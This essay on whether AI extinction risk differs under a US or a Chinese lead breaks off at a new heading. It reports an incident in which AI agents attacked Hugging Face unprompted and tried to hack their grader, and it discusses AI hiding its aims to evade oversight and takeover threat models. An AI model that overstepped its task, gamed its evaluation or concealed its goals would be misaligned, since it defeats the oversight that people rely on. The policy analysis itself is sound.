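# Extinction Risk from Transformative AI Under a US Lead and Under a Chinese Lead

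## What the question asks

Researchers and officials disagree about whether the risk of human extinction from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on which country builds it first. In practice, the dispute is about the United States and China, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the strongest systems.

The question usually comes up in arguments over whether to pause AI development. Supporters of a pause want developers to stop making their systems more powerful until somebody knows how to keep such systems under control. Opponents reply that if American companies stop, China will build more powerful systems first. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made a similar argument in July 2026, after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that went straight to the top of a popular coding leaderboard. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The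 US Faster Than Before* reports that Sacks said the United States should not slow development with excessive regulation.

That reply combines several claims. One is that a pause in a single country leaves the danger in place because the other country carries on, which would be true of any rival. Another is that a Chinese AI would be more likely than an American one to escape its makers and kill people. Often there is also a worry that a Chinese AI that did obey its makers would serve a worse government. Many people hold that last view with good reason, but it concerns politics after humanity has survived, and someone who holds it strongly may give a higher figure for extinction under a Chinese lead than their views on extinction alone would support.

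### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a weaker condition than superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Extinction may not require superintelligence. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that millions of roughly human-level AIs running large parts of the economy and of the world's weapons could end up in a destructive conflict with people.

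An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend and would not accept. Misalignment alone need not be a disaster, since the system's owners may notice and switch it off. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or shut down an AI that acts against them. Extinction means the death of all or nearly all humans. The fear is that misalignment will lead to loss of control and then to extinction, but neither step is inevitable. Humans might permanently lose control and still survive, as animals do on a reserve.

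The answer depends a good deal on how that last case is classified. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish extinction, near-extinction (a drastic fall in population over thousands of years), loss of autonomy (people can no longer make meaningful choices), and a milder loss of control in which AIs hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in private life. They count the first three as failures to survive, but not the fourth. They also note that doom is less probable when it is defined more strictly.

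Public figures who warn about AI describe different outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 25% for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes far short of extinction, so the two figures are not estimates of the same event. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has joined its board, expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, and says most people could then die.

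Counting permanent disempowerment as well as extinction causes more trouble in a comparison between countries, because it can let politics back in. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone puts the chance of extinction at 10% whichever country leads. They also put the chance that humanity survives but permanently loses power over its future at 5% under a US lead and 15% under a Chinese one. They count a dictatorship that uses an obedient AI to stay in office forever as such a loss. The extinction risk is then the same under both leads. If the question also covers disempowerment, the risk is 15% under a US lead and 25% under a Chinese one, and none of the difference comes from AI escaping control.

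"Leads" is also ambiguous. For the extinction question, the leader is the country whose developers first build transformative AI, and its lead is how many months it is ahead of the runner-up. In ordinary speech, the leader is whoever is ahead today, so an estimate of the risk "with America in the lead" may include futures in which China overtakes it.

### Who is ahead in December 2026

American companies are ahead in AI. The research group Epoch AI keeps an index that combines a model's results on many tests into a single score, and from 2023 to the end of 2025 the top model was always American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. An American model still held the record in November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*.

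Recent measurements mostly compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies offer only through their own services. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so people often use this comparison as a stand-in for one between the US and China. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best public closed models, and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, 177 days behind. The lag is the time an open-weight model takes to reach a score that a closed model reached earlier.

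In cybersecurity the gap looks about twice as wide. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026). It had 160 points on the cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the strongest closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report these scores in *The Epoch Brief* and warn that some of them rest on only a few tests.

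Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. Its US government counterpart, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

So the range for public models is roughly three to seven months, but there is some reason to distrust the low end, because developers can tune a model, on purpose or not, to tests that everyone can see. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten behind on those with private questions. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that the July model did better on benchmarks than in practical use and was really about six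 months behind. The post adds that progress has sped up, so a six-month lead now represents more progress than it used to.

The gaps can also change suddenly, because models improve in large steps, with new releases every few months. After one day of testing, scaling01 (2026) found in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3 ranked third on a leading independent index, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI and noticeably above earlier Chinese flagships.

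Public scores are also incomplete. Some Chinese models are closed, so a comparison of open with closed models misclassifies or omits them. One is Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which came out on 16 November 2026, as TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes. The same roundup lists an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that only verified organisations may use. More important, the leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released, and outsiders know little about what Chinese companies are holding back. The gap between the best internal systems could be larger or smaller than the public one. The internal gap is the one that would matter in a race, since a company can use its best model to help build the next one without ever selling it.

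A gap between today's products also does not predict who will build transformative AI. Computing power may be a better guide. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. This makes it more likely, but not certain, that the United States will build transformative AI first. It has little to do with whether that would be safer.

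### Where the leader's identity could matter

A useful way to see what nationality might change is to ask how humanity could survive at all. Cappelen and colleagues find four main routes:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment.** Powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
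- **Oversight.** Powerful AI with dangerous goals exists, and humans reliably detect and disable it.

They treat these as layers, as in the "Swiss cheese" model that engineers use to analyze accidents. Each layer has holes, and humanity dies out only if a threat passes through all four.

The first layer is a scientific barrier to more capable AI, which would not depend on the developer or its government. The question also assumes that somebody has built transformative AI, so the barrier cannot have come very early. It could still come later, if AI could transform the economy but not overpower humanity.

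A ban depends on more than one government. A leader's government can order its own developers to stop, but the paper's objection to relying on a ban is that AI development is a race. Each party stands to gain a great deal by continuing, the risk falls on everybody, and if one party stops, its rivals go on creating risk. The runner-up's government therefore matters as much as the leader's. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident might bring governments together, provided that AI had plainly caused it and no one could blame a fault with an easy fix. The two countries could well differ in whether their governments would let the world learn of such an accident.

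Alignment depends mostly on the developer, which trains the system. It requires only that the AI have no goal that destroying humanity would serve, but the paper lists pressures that make this harder to achieve in any laboratory. Companies want AI workers that help them beat other companies. Almost any goal takes scarce resources that humans also want, and an AI with harmless aims may resist people who try to control it. If a developer did produce a powerful AI that ignored humans and left the planet, its engineers would go back to work and build one they could use. These pressures are not specific to China or the United States, but safety effort could differ between them. Safety effort is the time, staff and computing power that a developer devotes to making AI safe instead of more capable.

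Oversight involves both the developer, which monitors the system and can switch it off, and the government, which can demand inspections or order a shutdown the company would rather avoid. The main concern in the paper applies everywhere here too. More powerful systems need more reliable safeguards, and every safeguard depends at some point on something that can fail.

This example uses invented numbers to show how differences between developers affect the risk. Suppose alignment fails 30% of the time, and oversight fails in 40% of those cases. The risk is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. If a less careful developer's alignment fails 40% of the time, the risk is 16%. But a developer careless about training is probably careless about monitoring too, and if its oversight fails half the time, the risk is 20%, so two modest differences have raised it by two thirds. A careful developer and a careless one carry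 similar risks if the problem is so easy that alignment almost never fails, or so hard that alignment and oversight almost always fail.

### A Chinese lead as a sign and as a cause

Suppose two leader-conditional estimates put the probability of extinction higher given that China builds transformative AI first than given that the United States does. It does not follow that keeping the United States ahead would lower the risk by the difference.

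In a hypothetical world, extinction risk depends only on how close the race is. When the lead is narrow, developers cut corners and the risk is 25%. When it is wide, the leader has time to be careful and the risk is 10%. Both figures hold whichever country leads. Now suppose that 80% of Chinese leads are narrow, compared with 30% of American leads. This is plausible because China is behind today, and in most futures where it finishes first, it will have overtaken the United States late and by a small margin.

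| Who builds transformative AI first | Share of narrow races (risk 25%) | Share of wide races (risk 10%) | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 80% | 20% | 22% |
| United States | 30% | 70% | 14.5% |

The Chinese row is 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 10% = 22%, and the American row is 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 10% = 14.5%. Nationality causes none of this 7.5-percentage-point gap, which arises because a Chinese lead is a sign that the race was probably close.

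The causal figure comes from changing the leader while holding the rest of the world fixed. If China finishes first in one future out of five, narrow races make up 40% of all futures (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30%). If the United States won every race and each race stayed as close as before, the risk would be 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 10%, or 16%. It would also be 16% if China won every race. Nationality has no effect here because the example assumes that risk depends only on how close the race is.

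That 16% is also the overall risk in this world. Someone who takes "the US leads" to mean that the US is ahead today would therefore report 16%, while someone who takes it to mean that the US builds transformative AI first would report 14.5%.

The conditional figures can even be higher for the country whose lead would make any given race safer. If the American figures in the example stayed the same but Chinese developers were somewhat safer than American ones in both kinds of race, with a risk of 20% in narrow races and 8% in wide ones, the estimate given a Chinese lead would be 17.6%, still above the American 14.5%.

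Chinese leads may, however, be narrow because they are Chinese. Washington might panic when it sees Beijing pull ahead and pour money into catching up, where Beijing in the same position would have let the gap widen. In that case, the leader's identity causes the narrow lead, which in turn causes the deaths. All 7.5 points would then be a real effect, and a policy that kept the United States ahead without making the race closer would lower the risk by that much. The table would look the same whether or not this is true, so estimating the effect of such a policy requires knowing why the Chinese races were closer, which can't be learned from the two percentages.

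## The case that a US lead lowers the risk

People who think a US lead would make extinction less likely usually give one or more of four reasons. They argue that Western developers would put more work into alignment, that only the United States can get far enough ahead to slow down when it needs to, that warning signs would reach the public in an open society, and that people who worry about AI have more influence over American companies and officials than over Chinese ones. Someone can accept any of these reasons and reject the rest. The argument about slowing down depends on who is ahead today, while the others depend on what the two countries are like.

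### More people work on alignment in the West

Most research on misaligned AI, and most proposals for preventing it, have come from Western countries. China has some safety researchers, but far fewer people there have thought hard about how a superintelligent AI might escape control. Supporters of a US lead conclude that an American project would put more effort into safety, because more of its staff and managers would understand why it was necessary.

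In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) claims that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". The passage gives no evidence that Chinese projects would be less careful, and much of the essay is about American failures. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked, without being asked to, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei thinks a more capable swarm, no worse aligned than this one, could have caused catastrophic damage. He adds that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents are hard to reconcile with his claim that US companies are carefully preventing alignment risks.

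Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls his case for the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard's objection is mostly about military power, where a better model is not enough to win a war because drones also need factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers. But the objection applies at least as well to the claim about alignment.

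Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that compares a future in which the United States keeps its lead with one in which China catches up, offers more evidence. Anthropic accepts that a growing number of researchers in China worry about AI safety, but says this has not brought Chinese safety practices up to American standards. The paper reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, though a company can test its models without publishing the results. Its other examples are mostly models that fail to refuse dangerous requests, such as questions about weapons. These tests show whether a model will help malicious people, which is a different problem from whether it has goals of its own. A developer that neglects one problem may well neglect the other, but the link is indirect.

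Even if Chinese developers are less careful today, being Chinese may not be the reason. The West has more alignment researchers partly because it has led in AI research generally, so a China that had overtaken the United States would probably have more of them than it does now. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects other companies to adopt safety techniques once somebody has published them, and a Chinese company could do the same. It would then need less expertise of its own, but using the techniques would still take time and computing power. So the argument depends less on how many alignment researchers a country has than on whether its developers would devote time and computing power to safety.

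### A lead long enough to spend on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in June 2024 in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. He thinks alignment would be hardest then, and that developers might need to wait six months for better evidence that their systems were safe, or move a large share of their computing power from capabilities to alignment. They could do either only if no rival was about to overtake them. Aschenbrenner writes that the United States could "cash in" parts of a healthy lead to get safety right, and that a "2 year vs. a 2 month lead could easily make all the difference." With a two-month lead, he expects Americans to race through the explosion out of fear of the CCP, with no margin for safety.

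Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead could let the United States enforce safety rules on other countries, much as it offered help with peaceful nuclear power in return for promises not to build bombs. He considers a treaty between equals fanciful, because each side would fear that the other was about to abandon it and reach superintelligence first. Anthropic is more hopeful about talking to Beijing, but also thinks the talks would go best while the United States was far ahead.

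Amodei uses the same reasoning to argue that companies in democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects, or China could pull ahead. He believes that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities, it would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, puts China about six or seven months behind the United States. If China kept up its present speed, a six-month delay of the kind Aschenbrenner describes would use up nearly all of that lead, and Amodei's extra year would exceed it.

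But China might not keep up its current pace if American companies slowed down, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. Chinese developers save a great deal of effort by training on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and by copying methods already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind without these advantages.

A US pause could last considerably longer than the US lead if Chinese progress depends partly on new American work. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and stops completely. China catches up in seven months if it continues at full speed, but in 14 if half its speed came from following the United States. In general, a lead of *L* months allows a pause of *L* / (1 − *s*) months, where *s* is the share of Chinese progress that depends on new American work. The one-half is an invented figure, and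 the formula overstates the slowdown in China early in a pause, because Chinese companies could keep learning for a while from models that American companies had already released.

ChinaTalk considers two milder policies. Limits on computing power, or on the use of AI to automate AI research, would reduce the US lead substantially but probably not eliminate it. If companies instead tested finished models for longer before releasing them, China would have fewer new models to learn from, and the US lead would probably stay the same or even grow. But longer testing would not slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies. It would give them more time to check the models they sell, but little extra time to align the stronger systems they use to build the next generation.

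A national lead is also split among several companies. The pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic plans to pause at the most capable AI it can control and "burn its lead" on alignment research, but that this lead will probably be less than a month. A seven-month gap between the United States and China does not give a company time to pause if its American rival is three weeks behind, unless the two slow down together. Amodei therefore wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He says some forms of agreement would be legally difficult and would need government support.

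Espionage could also erase the US lead. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China could easily infiltrate American laboratories and steal the key algorithms, or even a finished model. A less cautious thief could then get through the intelligence explosion faster and come out ahead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei believes better security and tighter chip restrictions could widen the US lead over the next three to five years. Anthropic estimates that a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if Washington acts against both distillation and evasion of its export controls. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* suggests why it might not. In September 2026 the administration was still open to selling China some advanced Nvidia chips, and it had to worry that Beijing would restrict rare earth exports in return.

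The argument depends most on the US government putting safety ahead of speed once it has a comfortable lead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to doubt that it would. They point to the Trump administration's promise to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning, and argue that trying to be first encourages both countries to cut safety work and regulation. They think China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American push for a bigger lead could start the race that the lead is supposed to make safe. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead might convince Beijing that its chance to act was running out, and that China might then attack American interests or move against Taiwan.

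Aschenbrenner's argument does not assume that Americans are more careful than the Chinese by temperament. A Chinese project two years ahead would have the same room to slow down, but China is less likely to gain such a lead because it is behind. Widening the American lead would lower the risk only if the US used the extra time to slow down.

### Warning signs that the public can see

Censorship and state control of the media could keep a serious AI accident in China secret. People who make this argument often cite the suppression of information about the origins of COVID-19. In the United States, an employee can go to a newspaper, a court can order a company to hand over documents, and voters can press the government to act. On this view, an early accident would be more likely to make an American project change course than a Chinese one.

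The Hugging Face attack is some evidence for this. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a conversation from September 2026, the writer Jasmine Sun recalls that in mid-August the attack was not yet big news and politicians were mostly talking about data centers. New reports then showed that the attack was much worse than people had thought, and a post by Jacob Coxon, who had publicly resigned from Anthropic, spread far outside the AI industry. Sun thinks fear of misaligned agents merged with already widespread anger at AI companies. Researchers who warn of extinction soon appeared on Joe Rogan's and Tucker Carlson's shows.

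The attack also changed what some powerful people did. Together with AI's growing ability to build its successors, it convinced Amodei to call for slower progress. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like employees'. By November, Amodei writes, the White House had backed similar steps for the whole industry. It is much less clear that publicity would have been enough to stop a profitable project, since nobody had to stop one.

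Publicity also helps only if the AI's misbehavior becomes visible while people can still stop it. The agents at Hugging Face were easy to catch and did little economic damage. If a more capable system behaved well until no one could stop it, journalists in either country would have nothing to report before then.

An American project might not be open. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, as Rendall and colleagues note, and the original Manhattan Project was secret. Aschenbrenner wants laboratories to guard their secrets so that China cannot steal them. Stricter security makes it harder for employees to tell the public that something has gone wrong, so the measures that protect a US lead could weaken the case for trusting the United States with it. Outside evaluators with a duty to report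 incidents, such as those Amodei proposes, might reconcile security with openness, because few people would learn the technical secrets but the company could not decide alone what counted as an accident.

Even if no newspaper reported an accident, Chinese officials could learn of it from the company and order changes. The argument therefore needs evidence that officials who face no public pressure would do less, and the example of COVID-19 is evidence only that they might hide what they knew.

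### Influence over companies and officials

Many people who campaign against extinction risk are American or work closely with Americans, and some know the leaders of the companies personally. If they can persuade those leaders to stop at a dangerous moment, they gain the time it takes the next developer to catch up, so their influence matters more the further behind China is.

The same reasoning applies to governments. The US government might be readier to propose an international pause if it felt comfortably ahead. The Chinese government might take a warning about extinction more seriously from the country with the most to lose by stopping, since a warning from the country in second place can look like a trick to gain time.

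The heads of the largest American AI companies now talk about the danger. Amodei has called for slower progress, and Kumari reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, named loss of control as one of two major risks and said that alignment techniques needed to stay ahead of capabilities. President Donald Trump, however, has used the prospect of a Chinese lead to argue against caution. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that two days after Amodei's September essay appeared, Trump described efforts to slow AI as a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

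Beijing was no more receptive. China's foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering, and *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, said the essay was full of provisions for containing China. This was an easy reply to make because Amodei had asked in the same essay for both cooperation on safety and continued limits on chip sales to China. Some cooperation was still possible. The White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents that same month, and Amodei welcomed it.

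People who worry about AI can also influence the industry in ways that raise the risk. Anthropic's founders worried about AI from the start, and Amodei hopes that a careful leading company will pull its rivals toward better practices, but he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". CA23 is harsher and describes Anthropic's real strategy as racing as fast as possible to the most capable AI that it thinks it can control. If worried people have shaped the American industry, they deserve some blame for its speed as well as some credit for its safety teams, and the influence argument counts only the credit.

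This argument is also the most likely to go out of date. A new president could be more or less receptive than Trump, and campaigners who now have few contacts in China could gain some. Those campaigners can use the argument to see where they can do the most good, but it is a weak basis for predicting how dangerous a project would be in several years.

### Loss of control and authoritarian rule

All four reasons are about AI that escapes control, but prominent supporters of a US lead have written mostly about AI that obeys the wrong government. Aschenbrenner spends most of his chapter on military power and dictatorship. He compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War, and fears that a dictator with an army of obedient robots could rule forever. He discusses alignment mainly in a later section, which also covers new biological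 weapons and the states and terrorists who might use them.

Anthropic devotes most of its paper to repression, military uses of AI and the supply of chips. In one short section, it argues that a close race would push companies to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. The specific dangers it discusses there are cyberattacks and weapons, not an AI that acts against its makers.

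Amodei's September essay has the opposite balance. He gives loss of control as a main reason for slowing down and China as the main reason for not slowing down too much. In explaining the dangers of a Chinese lead, he gives alignment half a sentence, then says that even if Chinese projects avoid those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard sees a contradiction, since Amodei fears that AI will escape control but treats it as an obedient weapon when he turns to China. Strictly, there is no contradiction, because Amodei considers the alignment risks first and then the case where Chinese projects avoid them. But Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength, and Amodei does not answer that in the passage.

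The two concerns also lead to different policies. Someone who mainly fears Chinese dominance has a reason to keep the lead "as large as possible", a phrase NDTV quotes from Amodei's essay. Someone who mainly fears loss of control wants a large lead so that there is time to work on alignment, and each month used this way shortens the lead because China keeps working. A government with both concerns has to decide how much of its lead to give up for alignment.

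In conversation, people can easily switch between reasons for favoring a US lead. One participant in an online discussion reported hearing the same people say at one time that they mainly worried about China because it would raise the chance of an AI takeover, and at another that they mainly worried about Chinese values shaping the future. The participant suspected that they chose whichever reason would best persuade the listener. This is one person's impression, and people can sincerely hold both views. Another participant held both, but gave slightly more weight to the chance to use a lead for safety work without an international agreement, and said the ranking might be different in six months.

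A third analysis estimated that about two fifths of the harm of a Chinese win would come from a higher risk of misaligned AI taking over, and three fifths from a worse future if it did not. It cautioned that the higher takeover risk may partly reflect a close race, since a Chinese win would also be a sign of one.

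## The case that a Chinese lead could be as safe or safer

Some people who dislike the Chinese government still think a Chinese lead would carry no more risk of extinction than an American one, and perhaps less. Their main argument is that the CCP wants above all to stay in power, which gives it a selfish reason to stop an AI it cannot control. They also argue that Beijing can impose one decision on the whole industry, that it may not be racing to superintelligence, and that many of its leaders trained as engineers. Most of these arguments are about whether the government would be willing to stop a dangerous project. Only the point about engineers is about whether it would notice the danger, which is also what the most serious objections are about.

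### The party's interest in control

Much of the basis for this argument comes from Victor Shih, who directs the 21st Century China Center at UC San Diego. In a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Xi Jinping's paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, Shih pointed to a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who would probably oversee any large state AI project. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding said that China had to invest in AI but could not go all out without knowing what the brakes were, so it had to develop the brakes at the same time.

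Shih's explanation is that the party fears somebody abroad, at home or within its own ranks will use AI to usurp it, and wants a way to stop everything if that happens. He expects it to place people in government agencies and in companies that use AI, with the job of slowing or stopping it when needed. He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI startup, already has someone at its headquarters who can shut it down, because every major Chinese internet company has such a team.

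Shih was talking mostly about people who misuse AI, but an essay posted online in June 2026 applied his remarks to an AI that acts on its own. Amodei often describes future AI as a country of geniuses in a data center, and a government like China's might well see that as an invasion. By this reasoning, the more obsessed with power someone thinks the party is, the more they can rely on it to shut down a rogue AI.

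The argument does not depend on Chinese leaders caring about foreigners or future generations, or even believing that AI could kill everyone. An AI that ignored orders or gained influence over officials would threaten the party long before it threatened humanity, so the party might act sooner than a government waiting for evidence of a catastrophe.

The party has a strong motive to stop an AI that openly disobeys, but a much weaker one to stop an AI that hides its aims. When Patel asked what would make officials shut an AI down, Shih's example was one that produced material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than the censors could contain it. An AI with goals of its own would have no reason to do that and good reason to seem loyal. The party could use a seemingly loyal AI to watch officials and enforce ideology, so leaders might be reluctant to give it up on a suspicion.

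The party's desire for control could also get in the way of safety work. Shih blames many of China's policy mistakes on the party's determination to keep all of its power, including power it doesn't need to survive. He says it would accept slower growth or some deaths rather than let scientists become more independent. Outside experts who could declare a leading company's best model unsafe would be independent in just this way. The party might insist on controlling the safety measures itself and refuse to let anyone else test them.

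The party could also lose power for reasons other than a rogue AI. Shih says that beating the United States matters a great deal to Xi Jinping personally. If Xi thought that American superintelligence was a few months away, fear of losing power would give him a reason to keep going as well as a reason to stop. The regime-interest argument is therefore most convincing when China has a long lead or the United States has also stopped. Aschenbrenner's argument for an American lead shares this condition.

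### One decision for the whole country

A US president who concluded that AI had become too dangerous would need legal authority to stop private companies, and might need Congress to provide it. Opponents could make the warning a partisan issue, and half the country might reject it because of who gave it. Companies would keep building AI while politicians argued. Even if the president did stop them, the next president could reverse the policy.

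Xi faces much less resistance. Shih describes how most decisions have moved into "leading small groups", committees in which Xi outranks nearly everyone else. Before a meeting, an aide gives him a briefing book with the policy options, and his choice in effect becomes law. Members of the Politburo, the party's top body of about two dozen people, used to have some freedom in their own fields, but now Xi may purge a member who stalls. If Xi became convinced that a project could end in disaster, no opposition party or company could block an order to stop it.

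But Xi would have to be convinced first, and central control would enforce a decision to continue just as forcefully. China's Zero-COVID policy lasted long after its costs were obvious, and Shih says that nobody in the leading groups would dare to disagree with Xi. Central control therefore makes both a quick, complete stop and a project that nobody can stop more likely. It lowers the risk only if Xi, or whoever succeeds him, is likely to take loss of control seriously. Patel said that the American system, by comparison, can at least in theory survive a leader who is not up to the job.

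People who expect a state-led effort in China also hope it would have fewer domestic rivals. The leading US companies may be only weeks apart, so a single national project with the same lead over other countries could devote far more of its lead time to safety.

China has competing AI developers rather than a single national project, so a Chinese developer can lose its place to a domestic rival, just as one in California can. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, said in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post that the Chinese government gives its "very aggressive" startups a lot of freedom and lets winners emerge from the competition. In January 2026, founders or leading researchers from four competing developers (Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba's Qwen team and Tencent) spoke at the same summit in Beijing, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation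 of 2026*.

Beijing could merge these companies or send all the best chips to one of them. Shih thinks this would encroach on several senior officials' authority, but that Xi could order it. Washington could also take over its own developers as they neared superintelligence, so this makes a Chinese lead safer only if Beijing would act sooner or more thoroughly. Beijing might also do it for speed rather than safety, since governments usually concentrate resources to go faster. A merger might end the race among Chinese companies but start a more intense one with the United States.

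### Whether China is racing

If China is not trying to reach superintelligence first, its developers may be under less pressure to cut corners. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI governance, is the best-known defender of the view that China is not trying to do so. His paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that "US-associated actors" have constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. In a passage that appears in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he adds that the existing race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks, is mostly among American companies.

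He also thinks that many who tell the story profit from it, through investments or lighter regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by his co-author on a later study, makes the same case. It cites the investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese global dominance the greatest single risk of AI in an essay opposing AI safety rules. But a claim can be true even if people benefit from making it, and the better evidence is what China's government and companies have done.

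In April 2025, ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presented a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. Much of the debate was about what the Politburo meant in 2023 when it called for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or simply general-purpose AI. A later article in the party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, explained the term as AI that can do several tasks, in contrast to specialized AI, and did not discuss machines smarter than people.

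The Skeptic also looked at spending on computing infrastructure. When the industry ministry funded "AGI", it asked for data centers with 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. China had added about a million AI chips in 2024, but they were spread over many small sites that were often partly idle. Alibaba planned to spend $52 billion on infrastructure over three years, the most of any private Chinese company. That came to about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon alone had spent $77.8 billion in 2024.

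ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially about the government, but that the Believer had good evidence about the companies. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said, "Our destination is AGI." Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI his company's ultimate goal and noted that wages make up half of the world's economic output. Moonshot's head called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Zhipu's founder went further and spoke of research on superintelligence and on "superalignment", the problem of aligning it. Others were doubtful, including Baidu's head, who said nobody knew how to reach human-level AI.

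The evidence has since shifted toward the Believer. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab notes that the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AGI and general-purpose models separately, so the old ambiguity is no longer a reason to dismiss the phrase. But AGI does not appear in the plan's summary, and the government still talks mostly about using AI in industry and making up for a shrinking workforce. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in AGI but not convinced that it is near. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, agrees that China is ahead in spreading AI through its society but denies that this has led it to play down AGI. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, cite an NBC report from October 2025 that people in China had started to talk about superintelligence.

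Qian also reports that many American developers expect an intelligence explosion in software, while many Chinese scientists think human-level AI will need to act in the physical world, through robots, and learn from the results. Wu argues that an AI cannot improve itself indefinitely on data that people have already written down, but that enough cycles of real-world feedback could take it beyond its training. Building robots and learning from their failures takes time, so each cycle would be much slower than in software, and people would have longer to notice that something was going wrong.

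Chinese developers are already using AI to develop AI, though, without waiting for robots. MiniMax, a company that its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai reported a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days and learned from its own work. Neither presented this as the start of an intelligence explosion. Qian argues that companies automate coding because it is useful whatever they believe about AGI, so speeches and plans are a poor guide to how close Chinese companies are to self-improving AI.

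Even if the Skeptic is right about China's restraint today, that restraint is only limited evidence of how China would behave in the lead. China is behind and has much less computing power, so to finish first it would probably have to change its mind and begin to race. ChinaTalk said the signs of such a change would be a sudden concentration of resources and a shift in the tone of public statements. After that change, Beijing might be no more patient than Washington. The present restraint would be more likely to last if China could take the lead without hurrying, either because American companies had stopped or because the slower route through robots turned out to be the one that worked.

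### Leaders trained as engineers

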